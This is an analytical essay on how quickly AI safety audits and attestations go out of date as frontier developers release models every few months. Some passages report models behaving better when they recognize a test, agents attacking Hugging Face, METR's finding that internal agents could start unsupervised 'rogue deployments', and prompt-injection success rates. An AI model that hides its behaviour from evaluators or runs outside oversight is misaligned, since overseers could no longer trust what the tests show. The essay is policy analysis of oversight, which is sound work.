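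The same quantities determine the age of the evidence. If the audit covers January to December and the report comes out at the end of the following April, the evidence is 4 to 16 months old on publication day. By the time the next annual report is due, it is 16 to 28 months old.

The table repeats the calculation for reports issued every six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act would allow for the largest developers, and for a lag of one month. The gap between releases is two months throughout.

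| Schedule | Newer models on publication day | Newer models just before the next report | Age of evidence on publication day | Age of evidence just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, four-month lag | 2 | 8 | 4 to 16 months | 16 to 28 months |
| Six-monthly, four-month lag | 2 | 5 | 4 to 10 months | 10 to 16 months |
| Yearly, one-month lag | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 to 13 months | 13 to 25 months |
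| Six-monthly, one-month lag | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 to 7 months | 7 to 13 months |

Doubling the number of reports cuts the worst case from eight models to five, but it makes no difference on publication day, when only the lag matters. A faster auditor helps throughout the cycle, because each month cut from the lag removes half a model. The four-month lag is an assumption, since the Illinois law sets no limit, and a developer with a slow auditor could do much worse.

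The calculation also assumes that releases are evenly spaced, that each report covers a full period (twelve or six months) and follows the last one on schedule, and that the auditor ignores anything that happened after the period closed. It counts every release equally, whatever its size.

The 2026 releases allow a rough check of these predictions. If an auditor had published a report on calendar year 2025 on April 30, 2026, Anthropic would already have released two newer top models and OpenAI three, against a predicted two. By November 30, each would have released six, against a predicted 5.5.

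Meanwhile the models that the auditor did cover are disappearing. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 and GPT-5.1 on March 11, so the readers of that April report could no longer have used either one there. GPT-5.5 arrived on April 23 and left ChatGPT on October 14, after 174 days. An auditor's report on 2026, published at the end of April 2027, would be the first to cover its release, more than six months after ChatGPT users lost it. (Software developers can keep using GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, so it hasn't vanished altogether.)

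### Are many of these releases too minor to count?

A developer might reply that a count of eight, or nineteen, sounds alarming but consists mostly of small updates, cheap variants and reworked versions of models the auditor has already seen. This objection has some merit, since nine of the 21 launches in the first table were not top models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) describes a small model for quick, repetitive work, which scored well below Sonnet 5.5 on a test of professional tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models of the time. Being newer than the last audit is probably not, by itself, a good reason to worry about either model.

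Some launches also share an underlying model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so the table counts each such pair once. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 system card for safety details because the two used the same model.

But this objection applies mainly to the figure of nineteen. The figure of eight already leaves out the cheaper models, because it is based on how often the two companies released *top* models, which was every two months.

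A low price is also not good evidence of low risk. Sonnet 5 came close to Opus 4.8 in general performance 33 days after Opus 4.8 was released. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol, released 26 days after Astra, as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. The GPT-6.2 launch is the strongest evidence against the objection. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, the company's highest risk level. In November, the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Sol as a model for everyday work.

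A small change in version number can mislead in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by only 5.2% on one test of AI agents, but it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself and might be cautious, but a new rating normally brings new safeguards. InfoCity reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for this launch. An auditor whose audit period ended in October would not have examined either change.

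The right count depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking whether a developer published a transparency report for every new or substantially modified model should use the gap between all releases, because missing reports on cheap models count too. Someone concerned with the most dangerous capabilities should use the gap between top models, then look for exceptions like GPT-6.2 Sol. Neither gap counts updates that developers make without changing a model's name.

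### Did the pauses of 2026 slow the pace?

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

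OpenAI's top models arrived more slowly after the attack, with an average gap of 51 days up to GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 days after it. But this compares only three gaps with two, and the longest gap of the year, 77 days, ended just before the attack. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) already described OpenAI as lagging behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. The clearest effect was the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reduced the count by one model. Its release in October would have split the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in two. Meanwhile, OpenAI's releases of all kinds sped up, from one every 42 days before GPT-6 Astra to one every 25 days after it.

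Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after launch. It launched Sonnet 5 on June 30 and restored access to the other two models the next day. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the company released four models in the next two months. Three of the four were not top models, and the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were longer than its earlier average of 52. This could suggest that Anthropic slowed down where it mattered most, though a single gap is weak evidence.

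On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay, moving the early training of Anthropic's next model from November to January to strengthen the company's safety and security measures, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the delay applies to pre-training, usually the first stage in turning a company's research into a product, and will last at least six weeks. Any effect on releases will come in 2027 or later.

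Six weeks is also less than one gap between top models, so a one-off delay of that length would lower the count by about 0.7. To cut the worst case under a yearly audit from eight models to four, a developer would have to consistently leave four months between top models.

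## What does an audit opinion say about models released after it?

An audit opinion covers a stated date or period, so it contains no conclusion about models released afterwards. If an auditor concludes that a developer followed its framework throughout 2027, a customer who starts using a new model in May 2028 can treat this as evidence about the company, much as an insurer uses a driver's record. But to apply the opinion to the new model, the customer has to make several assumptions that the auditor didn't check. These assumptions become harder to defend as new models become more advanced relative to the audited ones.

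### The warning auditors attach

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a listed company's controls over its financial reporting, requires auditors to warn readers in every report about projecting the conclusion into future periods, since "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions" or people may follow them less carefully. Insight Assurance gave almost the same warning in its report on METR.

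Both things could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose it tests every new model on 200 questions about dangerous biology, and last year's models got half of them right. If the new model gets them all right, the test can no longer show how much more it knows, even though everyone followed the procedure. Or suppose a rival launches a strong model, and the developer responds by cutting its testing from three weeks to four days. An executive approves the release before the last results arrive. The staff are no longer following the written procedure, which is the same as in the audited year.

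Auditors also check whether their own older evidence still holds. An auditor who gives an opinion as of December 31 may have tested a control in September. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor must decide how much more evidence to collect about the last three months. This depends on the type of control, the strength of the September evidence, the length of the gap and the chance that something significant has changed. If the risk is low, asking the staff may be enough.

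The rules are similar when an auditor relies on another firm's report about a supplier. If a lot of time has passed since the period that report covers, the auditor has to ask management what has changed at the supplier and may need to gather new evidence. Someone who reads an AI developer's 2027 report in November 2028 is reading it more than ten months after the period it covers, and usually can't do either.

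Some certifiers issue certificates for a future period. HITRUST, a US organization that certifies information security, has a sample certificate for AI security that is valid for one year from its date, subject to certain conditions. If the company fails to meet one of them, HITRUST investigates. An ordinary attestation doesn't commit the auditor to re-examine the company.

### Events before the auditor signs

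An auditor usually signs the opinion weeks or months after the audited period ends, and must pay some attention to events in between. The PCAOB's *AS 2801* calls this interval the "subsequent period". In a financial audit, the auditor reads the latest interim figures and board minutes, questions executives, asks the company's lawyers about disputes and obtains a letter from management about later events. The auditor doesn't have to keep re-examining matters the audit has already settled.

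Some subsequent events give new evidence about conditions that already existed at the end of the period. If a customer whose finances were already failing goes bankrupt in February, the company should reduce the value of that customer's debt in its December accounts. Other events create new conditions. If a fire ruins a healthy customer in February, the figures in the December accounts stay the same, though the company may need to mention the loss to avoid misleading readers.

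The distinction might work as follows for an AI developer whose audited year is 2027 and whose auditor signs in late March 2028. In February, an engineer discovers that the scoring software for a hacking test had been broken since November, and that a model released in December had actually failed the test. The fault existed in 2027, so the auditor has to reconsider the conclusion about 2027. Also in February, the developer launches a new model before its tests are complete. The launch happens in 2028, so it doesn't change the conclusion about 2027, however serious it is.

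The second event might still appear in the report. An auditor of controls who learns of a new condition with a material effect should add a paragraph that describes it or points to management's description. If an event shows that controls were already ineffective on the audited date, the auditor should give an adverse opinion. An auditor who can't determine the event's effect should decline to give an opinion. Readers might therefore learn that the developer had rushed the February launch, but they would get no opinion on the model itself.

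Auditors stop looking for subsequent events when they sign. If they later learn of a problem that existed at that date, they have to consider whether it would have changed the opinion, but a model launched in May 2028 isn't such a problem. These rules are for financial audits and wouldn't automatically apply to an attestation about AI safety, although the representation letter in an attestation serves a similar purpose. The rules may also change, since the PCAOB has started a project to modernize its standards in this area, according to 415 Group's *FAQs about reporting subsequent events*.

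### Bridge letters

Companies with SOC 2 reports customarily cover the months after an audit with a *bridge letter*, in which management states that the controls haven't changed significantly since the last report. Management, not the auditor, signs the letter. Foster-Key and Behl explain in *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* that the auditor doesn't test anything for the letter or check what it contains. The accounting firm Sensiba, in *Understanding Bridge Letters for SOC 2*, describes the letter's assurance as "interim (and unverified)".

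Some large companies issue these letters routinely. Salesforce's *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* page offers customers of one product a new letter each quarter, to go with the company's report on controls relevant to financial reporting. Salesforce doesn't write letters for individual customers or other periods.

No formal rule limits how long a bridge letter can cover, but Foster-Key and Behl say financial auditors generally don't want to rely on one for more than three months. They also say a company shouldn't use one after significant changes to its controls, and should instead consider commissioning an interim report or bringing the next audit forward.

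A three-month letter covers very little time for a frontier developer. If the audited year ends on December 31 and the report comes out four months later, the letter expires on March 31, a month before anyone outside the company has seen the report it extends. A developer that has rewritten its tests since the audited year ended shouldn't issue a letter at all.

A developer might also launch a far more capable model without changing any of its controls. Because the letter is about the controls, management could truthfully sign it even if the old tests were no longer hard enough for the new model.

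This matters less for some kinds of audit. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers a period that ended on June 30, 2026, before the five OpenAI launches from July to November in the release table above. But the rules on who can read a customer's conversations depend little on the model. Tests for dangerous capabilities depend on it much more, so an opinion about them goes out of date faster.

### From an old opinion to a new model

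To conclude from last year's favorable opinion that a new model is adequately safe, a customer has to assume that the release gate still operates, that the new model went through it, that the gate's tests are still valid for a more capable model, and that the safeguards still hold when people try to defeat them.

The probabilities below are invented. Each is conditional on the rows above it being true. The first row combines the two assumptions about the gate.

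| Assumption | How it might fail | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| The gate still operates and the new model went through it | A rushed launch, or a new exception for "minor" updates | 0.95 |
| The tests are still valid for this model | The model has outgrown them, or behaves differently when it recognizes a test | 0.80 |
| The safeguards still hold | Attackers have found a way around a filter | 0.90 |

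The chance that everything in the table holds is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684, or about 68%. No single row looks alarming, but together they leave almost a one-in-three chance that the argument fails somewhere. If it does, the old opinion is no longer a reason to think the model is harmless, though the model might be harmless even if its tests were useless.

Last year's audit bears mainly on the first row. Even if it had made the customer certain about the gate, the total would rise only to 72%. If good evidence about the new model's tests raised the second row from 0.80 to 0.95, the total would rise to 81%. The customer would therefore learn more from a careful look at those tests than from a more thorough audit of the previous year. A compliance auditor may not have judged how good the tests were even for the old models.

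Some evidence suggests that tests can lose value from one model to the next. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines Anthropic's safety documentation for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, that Opus 4.8 could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy when asked to. Opus 4.7, released six weeks earlier, was 68% accurate. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it would with customers, so identical scores from the two models might not mean the same thing.

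The chance that the argument holds for every new model falls as more models are released, and how far it falls depends on whether the doubts about each model are connected. If each of eight models had an independent 68% chance, the argument would hold for all eight only about 5% of the time. That figure is too low, because the eight would share much of the same gate, tests and safeguards, and if the tests are valid for one model they are more likely to be valid for the next. Under these assumptions, the real figure would be between 5% and 68%.

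### What six clean releases can show

Anthropic and OpenAI each released six top models between February and mid-November 2026. If an auditor examined six such releases and found that all of them went through the pre-release checks properly, that would still be a weak basis for predicting whether the next release will.

Assume that each release is an independent draw from the same process, with a fixed probability *p* that the developer breaches the gate. The chance of six clean releases in a row is then (1 − *p*)^6. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

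(1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

After six clean releases, the breach rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. After sixty, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. The next table shows how often a developer would get a clean record by luck.

| True breach rate | Chance that six releases are all clean | Chance that sixty releases are all clean |
|---|---|---|
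| 5% | 74% | 5% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 26% | Almost zero |
| 39% | 5% | Almost zero |

A developer that breached its gate at one release in ten would have a clean year more often than not.

The 39% figure is an upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession offers a simple way to make a best guess instead, starting from the assumption that every possible breach rate is equally likely. After six clean releases, it gives a one-in-eight chance of a breach at the next release and a 53% chance of at least one breach in the next eight, the number of top models released before the next yearly report in the earlier example. After sixty clean releases, the chance of at least one breach in the next eight would be 12%.

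The starting point is harsh because it treats a breach rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%. Someone with good reasons to trust the developer would start and end with a lower estimate, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the six releases.

The auditor examined all six of the past year's releases and found no breaches, so there were none unless the auditor made a mistake or the company hid something. For predicting the next release, though, even all six are a small sample of how the company behaves. The auditor can't make the sample bigger because there were no other releases to check, whereas a bank's auditor can draw on thousands of loan approvals a year.

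A developer could also try to enlarge the sample by counting its smaller models, which would give Anthropic twelve launches in the same months and lower the bound to 22%. Or it could count sign-offs. If each release needed ten, six releases would produce sixty. But the sign-offs wouldn't be independent, since a team in a hurry might skip several at once, so they would be weaker evidence than sixty separate releases.

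The auditor also has to check the gate directly at each release. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, six launches without a serious incident don't show that the gate worked, because the developer might have skipped its tests every time and been lucky.

The assumption that later releases come from the same process is doubtful too. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 records that Anthropic updated its frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, twice in the six weeks after releasing Opus 4.7. Anthropic calls both updates minor, and one didn't affect its risk assessments. The other reworded the threshold at which a model counts as able to help develop new chemical or biological weapons.

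### Why an old opinion is still useful

Companies usually change more slowly than their models. The people who can stop a launch, their reporting lines and their willingness to deliver bad news probably won't have changed completely six months after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", but they also say that governance and safety culture change more slowly, so auditors can examine them periodically. If an auditor found that the head of safety had twice delayed a launch against the wishes of the sales team, that finding would still be encouraging a year later.

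Financial auditors use old results in a similar way. The PCAOB allows an auditor to test a control less in later years if it did well in earlier audits and neither the control nor the process around it has changed. The auditor still has to vary the tests from year to year, partly so that the company can't predict them.

Unfavorable opinions probably stay useful for longer than favorable ones. Staff might be able to bypass the gate even after six clean releases, but a single bypass proves that they can. Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is. This is part of the case for reporting on controls, because a report of weak controls can alert investors to possible errors in future accounts even if this year's are correct. After an adverse opinion, a customer would be right to stay suspicious of new models until the developer showed that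 it had fixed the problem.

An annual audit can also influence launches that the latest report doesn't cover. Staff tempted to skip a test in May 2028 know that an auditor may ask for the results in early 2029. The prospect of that audit, rather than the last opinion, gives customers some reason for confidence in the new model.

### The safety buffer

Relying on older results is easier to justify if the developer plans for the delay. It can make its safeguards stronger than its current models require, and sufficient for any model it has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. A January test result would then still be useful for a model released in April, because the safeguards already allowed for some progress.

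Any schedule of periodic checks depends on a buffer like this, since the results for an earlier model have to stand in for those of a later one until the next check. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy effectively worked this way. A model's tests before release determined how much security Anthropic owed it, although a thief could have stolen the weights as soon as training ended. (Testing every model before launch would reduce the need for a buffer, but staff might rush the tests.)

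The argument works only if progress is fairly gradual and the next check comes before the buffer runs out. A yearly audit with a four-month lag doesn't meet the second requirement. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer's safeguards had a six-month buffer on December 31, 2027, and publishes the report on April 30, 2028. The buffer runs out at the end of June, two months after publication and ten months before the next report. With a report every six months and a one-month lag, the same buffer would run out only one month before the next report.

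Even the first two months depend on the auditor having examined the buffer. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework wouldn't examine the buffer unless the framework promised one.

Progress can also speed up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a developer that sized its buffer for the older rate would have about half the time it expected. That time could shrink again if AI systems do more of AI research.

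Cheaper models can also catch up sooner than a developer expects. GPT-6.2 Sol reached GPT-6 Astra's level of cyber risk within eleven weeks. If a developer had given its everyday models lighter safeguards because it assumed they were at least six months behind its best model, those safeguards would have been too weak.

A developer that measures its buffer from its latest public model will overestimate how much time it has if its staff are already using a stronger model internally.

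### How developers already reuse earlier results

Developers sometimes rely on an earlier model's results in their own safety documents, as OpenAI did for o3-pro. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more cautious approach. Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 an incremental improvement on Opus 4, so its safeguards team ran a shortened set of evaluations and looked for meaningful differences between the two. Anthropic also ran automated capability tests that its policy didn't require, partly to check its safety assumptions. This seems reasonable for a small update, because Anthropic tested whether the old results still applied.

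Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report on all its models, then uses the system card for each major release to explain whether the new model changes the analysis. Its policy requires a new analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Anthropic relied on such a comparison for Opus 4.8, which it found more capable than Opus 4.7 but less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed. It concluded that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.8 remained low.

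If a company has assessed a weaker and a stronger model, it is reasonable to expect a model between them in strength to have a risk between theirs. This inference is safer than applying an old audit opinion to a new model stronger than any the audit covered, because the audit provides no upper limit on that model's risk.

But even this comparison was incomplete, because a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the particular skill someone is worried about. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. One involved evading the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA, and the other predictions about RNA sequences. Anthropic gave these results little weight.

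A more capable model can also be easier to attack. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts on a user's behalf. For example, it was weaker against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards closed the gap in practice, but the essay disputes this for tasks in which the model operates a computer. With safeguards on and up to 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 14.3% against Opus 4.7 and 21.4% against Mythos Preview. An auditor who confirmed the Opus 4.7 figure in April would have misled customers about Opus 4.8, which replaced it in May.

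A buffer for gains in capability wouldn't have helped here, because the problem was that the new model resisted attacks less well. A developer can detect such a weakness only by testing the model.

Wider access can also create new risks. Anthropic gave only a strictly limited group access to Mythos Preview but put Opus 4.8 on general sale, so it had to consider two additional ways a misaligned model might cause harm, by undermining research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. An auditor's correct conclusion about a model with a few hundred vetted users may therefore not apply to a weaker model with millions of users.

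The essay also objects to the new wording of the weapons threshold. The old threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people make such weapons, and the new one is the ability to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments still hold. The essay considers the new threshold higher. If so, earlier findings that models were below the old threshold also hold for the new one, but a finding that Opus 4.8 is below the new threshold doesn't show that it would have been below the old one.

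Some of the essay's criticism goes too far. Anthropic ran new biological, cyber and autonomy evaluations on Opus 4.8 and carried over only the broader risk analysis, yet the essay describes it as having decided "not to test". The author also says that none of the objections shows the model is unsafe. The objections do show that ranking models by overall capability is a poor way to tell which old results still apply.

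Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For example, an auditor who had examined Mythos Preview might write that a conclusion about biological risk holds only while the developer keeps the same threshold and no newer model does better on the listed biology tests. Opus 4.8 would have broken both conditions, so a customer would have known on launch day that the conclusion no longer applied, without waiting for the next annual report.

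## Should auditors attest to the company or to each model?

An auditor who examines the whole company is more likely to notice that staff are skipping steps, or that the riskiest model has not been released, but one who examines a single model can find out more about what that model will do. Developers probably need both kinds of audit. The cheapest workable combination is a yearly opinion on the company's process for approving releases, with a short check of the records at each launch.

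The White House accord leaves the choice open. Its signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could therefore keep the pledge by hiring someone to audit its conduct or someone to test its models, though the two would find different things.

| Failure | Attestation about the company | Attestation about one model |
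|---|---|---|
| A manager presses staff to sign off early | Can find it through interviews and records | Unlikely to find it |
| A thief could reach the model's weights through a badly protected server | Can find it | Usually out of scope |
| Staff use a powerful model that the public never gets | Can find it | Finds nothing, because nobody submitted the model |
| The developer launches a model without the required approval | Can find it, perhaps a year later | Finds nothing unless the developer hired an auditor for that launch |
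| A new model is much better at hacking than the last one | Finds it only if the auditor reruns the tests | Can find it if the tests are hard enough |
| A new model is easier to trick with hidden instructions | Finds it only if the auditor reruns the tests | Can find it |

### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that the company should be the main unit. An auditor can be right about the thing they examined and still be wrong about how risky the company is. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four forms of it:

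- *Portfolio blindness*: the auditor examines the flagship model, but the developer also runs preview versions for partners, custom versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions.
- *Configuration drift*: the model stays the same, but the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- *Non-compositional safety*: each part is safe alone, but the whole isn't. For example, a model might refuse to plan an attack in one chat, while an attacker who splits the job across several chats gets every piece of the plan.
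- *Boundary mismatch*: the developer guards its public product well and its training servers badly. Someone who steals the weights can then run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, lead author Miles Brundage also founded a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, so he has a stake in giving auditors a broad role. But these errors are easy to recognize, and most would mislead someone who looked at only one model. Configuration drift is the exception, since a developer can also change its settings the day after a company-wide audit.

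If an auditor correctly concludes that a company ran every test it had promised, a customer might make the reverse mistake and assume that each of the company's models is hard to attack. Anthropic found through its own tests that Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than its predecessor on some tasks. A favorable opinion on Anthropic's conduct would have been accurate, but the customer would not have learned about the weakness from it.

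The case for attesting to the company is strongest for models that only staff can use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public announcement. An auditor who waits for a launch can't examine the model during that period, and never examines a model that the developer doesn't release.

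Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware, as well as its models and governance, to find models the company hasn't disclosed. If a developer can account for only 80% of its computing time, the rest might reflect poor bookkeeping or a large training run that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. They don't rate the company, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The examples below paraphrase Brundage and colleagues, who stress that the costs are loose estimates.

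| Level | Typical length | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | The auditor reproduced the developer's own capability tests and confirmed that this deployment followed the release gate | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
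| AAL-3 | Several years | The auditor can see all major training runs and deployments, and computing records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the developer kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

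Audits widen from a single system toward the whole company as the levels rise. At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor also interviews staff in several departments and reads release checklists and records of decisions, but the example conclusion is still about a single deployment. Everything the company does is presumed to be in scope only from AAL-3 up. Since AAL-2 is the highest level that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now, even their near-term version of a company audit would examine only a sample of what the company does.

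### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Developers can already get a company-level certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organization manages its AI. A certified company must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, set objectives, carry out internal audits, have senior management review the results, and correct what isn't working. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

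Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit in each year between full audits. A developer that releases a top model every two months would release 18 of them in those three years.

The standard applies to any organization that develops or uses AI, including a hospital that buys a scheduling tool, so it doesn't set a limit on how much help a model may give to someone building a weapon. A certifier checks that the developer has a process for assessing such risks and follows it, but doesn't test the models for dangerous capabilities or decide whether the developer's limits are strict enough. The developer also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so readers have to check whether it includes internal research models.

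The certificate is still useful evidence that someone is responsible for each task and that problems reach management. But a developer whose management system was in order could hold it without having a meaningful release gate.

### What outside testers do before a launch

Several organizations test individual models before release. The best known are METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others specialize, such as SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception.

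Outside testers' access varies a great deal. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most could only send a model questions and read its answers, and testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often only days. AISI and CAISI had deeper access to some Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the best cases, a tester might see the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before answering), use a version without the usual refusals, read a few internal documents and interview one employee.

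Testing conditions can also be poor. Developers sometimes update a model mid-test, which makes the earlier results useless, or switch testers to a weaker version without warning when their servers are busy. Even so, AISI and CAISI have found safety problems in time for developers to fix them before release, which a yearly auditor can't do for a model that is already on sale.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues note that METR also used OpenAI's private expectations about its future models to judge how the risk might develop. In its progress report, METR announced that it would start assessing each company "as an entity" instead of focusing on single models.

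METR's first such exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and the assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents in use inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing about it.

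METR could hardly have reached this conclusion by testing a model shortly before launch, because the conclusion depends on what companies let their agents do internally and how closely staff monitor them. The timing also helped, because if Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement in early April, they were already using it during METR's window, before the public knew about it.

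But a company-level report goes out of date too. METR published its findings on May 19, 64 days after the window closed, according to the dates in its *Featured Research*. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so each had a newer top model on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now lists a second exercise, for August to October 2026. Two exercises a year would roughly match the six-month maximum interval that the FRONTIER Act would set for the largest developers.

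### Why conclusions about one model expire quickly

Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-1 conclusions "have a short half-life". They don't specify how long the conclusions stay valid, but their description of AAL-1 suggests several reasons why that period would be short.

An AAL-1 auditor examines one system in a few settings. If the developer later gives the model access to email, the auditor's finding may no longer apply, even though the model has the same name and weights. The auditor also relies heavily on what the company says about the parts that no outsider has checked. The worst behavior that testers find in three weeks is only a minimum, because attackers will have the whole life of the model to look for something worse.

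Test results can also be a poor guide from the start. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. One possible reason is that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not, so testers may not be able to tell when a model has recognized someone.

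A company-level opinion avoids some of these problems, because a company's reporting lines don't change when a model gets a new tool, but it shares the others. For example, if an auditor confirms that a developer ran its tests properly, but the models behaved unusually well during those tests, the confirmation is accurate but reassures people more than it should.

### Should a launch trigger the audit?

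There is a serious case against tying duties to launches, even though testing every model before its launch seems the obvious way to keep up with releases. Launches are complicated, and the developer is usually in a great hurry. If a report has to be ready before a launch, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers will also use their time less efficiently than they would on a calmer schedule.

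Safety checks in aviation have come under this sort of pressure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the checking on behalf of the US regulator. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

Launch may also be the wrong time for duties to start. By then the staff have normally used the model for weeks, and a thief could have taken it at any time since training. If every duty starts at launch, people may act as though nothing dangerous can happen before it. A developer could keep a far stronger model inside the company for a year without triggering any duty, and a heavy burden at launch would give it one more reason to do so.

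A quarterly report would avoid much of this. It would come out on a fixed date whether or not a model had launched, and it could include internal models that are clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of internal-use risk, by default every three months, and the Illinois law will do the same once it takes effect. The interval would need to be shorter if AI systems began to speed up AI research considerably.

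The duty could instead start when staff first use a model. This would catch the risk earlier, but it would also move the rush earlier. Developers train and try out models all the time, so that moment would be hard to define, and they would resist disclosing unannounced products. Letting them report a few months afterward would make the duty easier to accept.

With any calendar report, a model can be in use long before the report arrives. Suppose an auditor reports on each quarter one month after it ends. The report would come four months after the launch of a model released on the first day of the quarter and one month after the launch of one released on the last day, for an average delay of two and a half months. At the 2026 pace of one top model about every two months, the typical top model would have a successor before its first report came out.

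GPT-5.5 launched on April 23, and the report on the second quarter would have come out on July 31, after 99 of the model's 174 days in ChatGPT.

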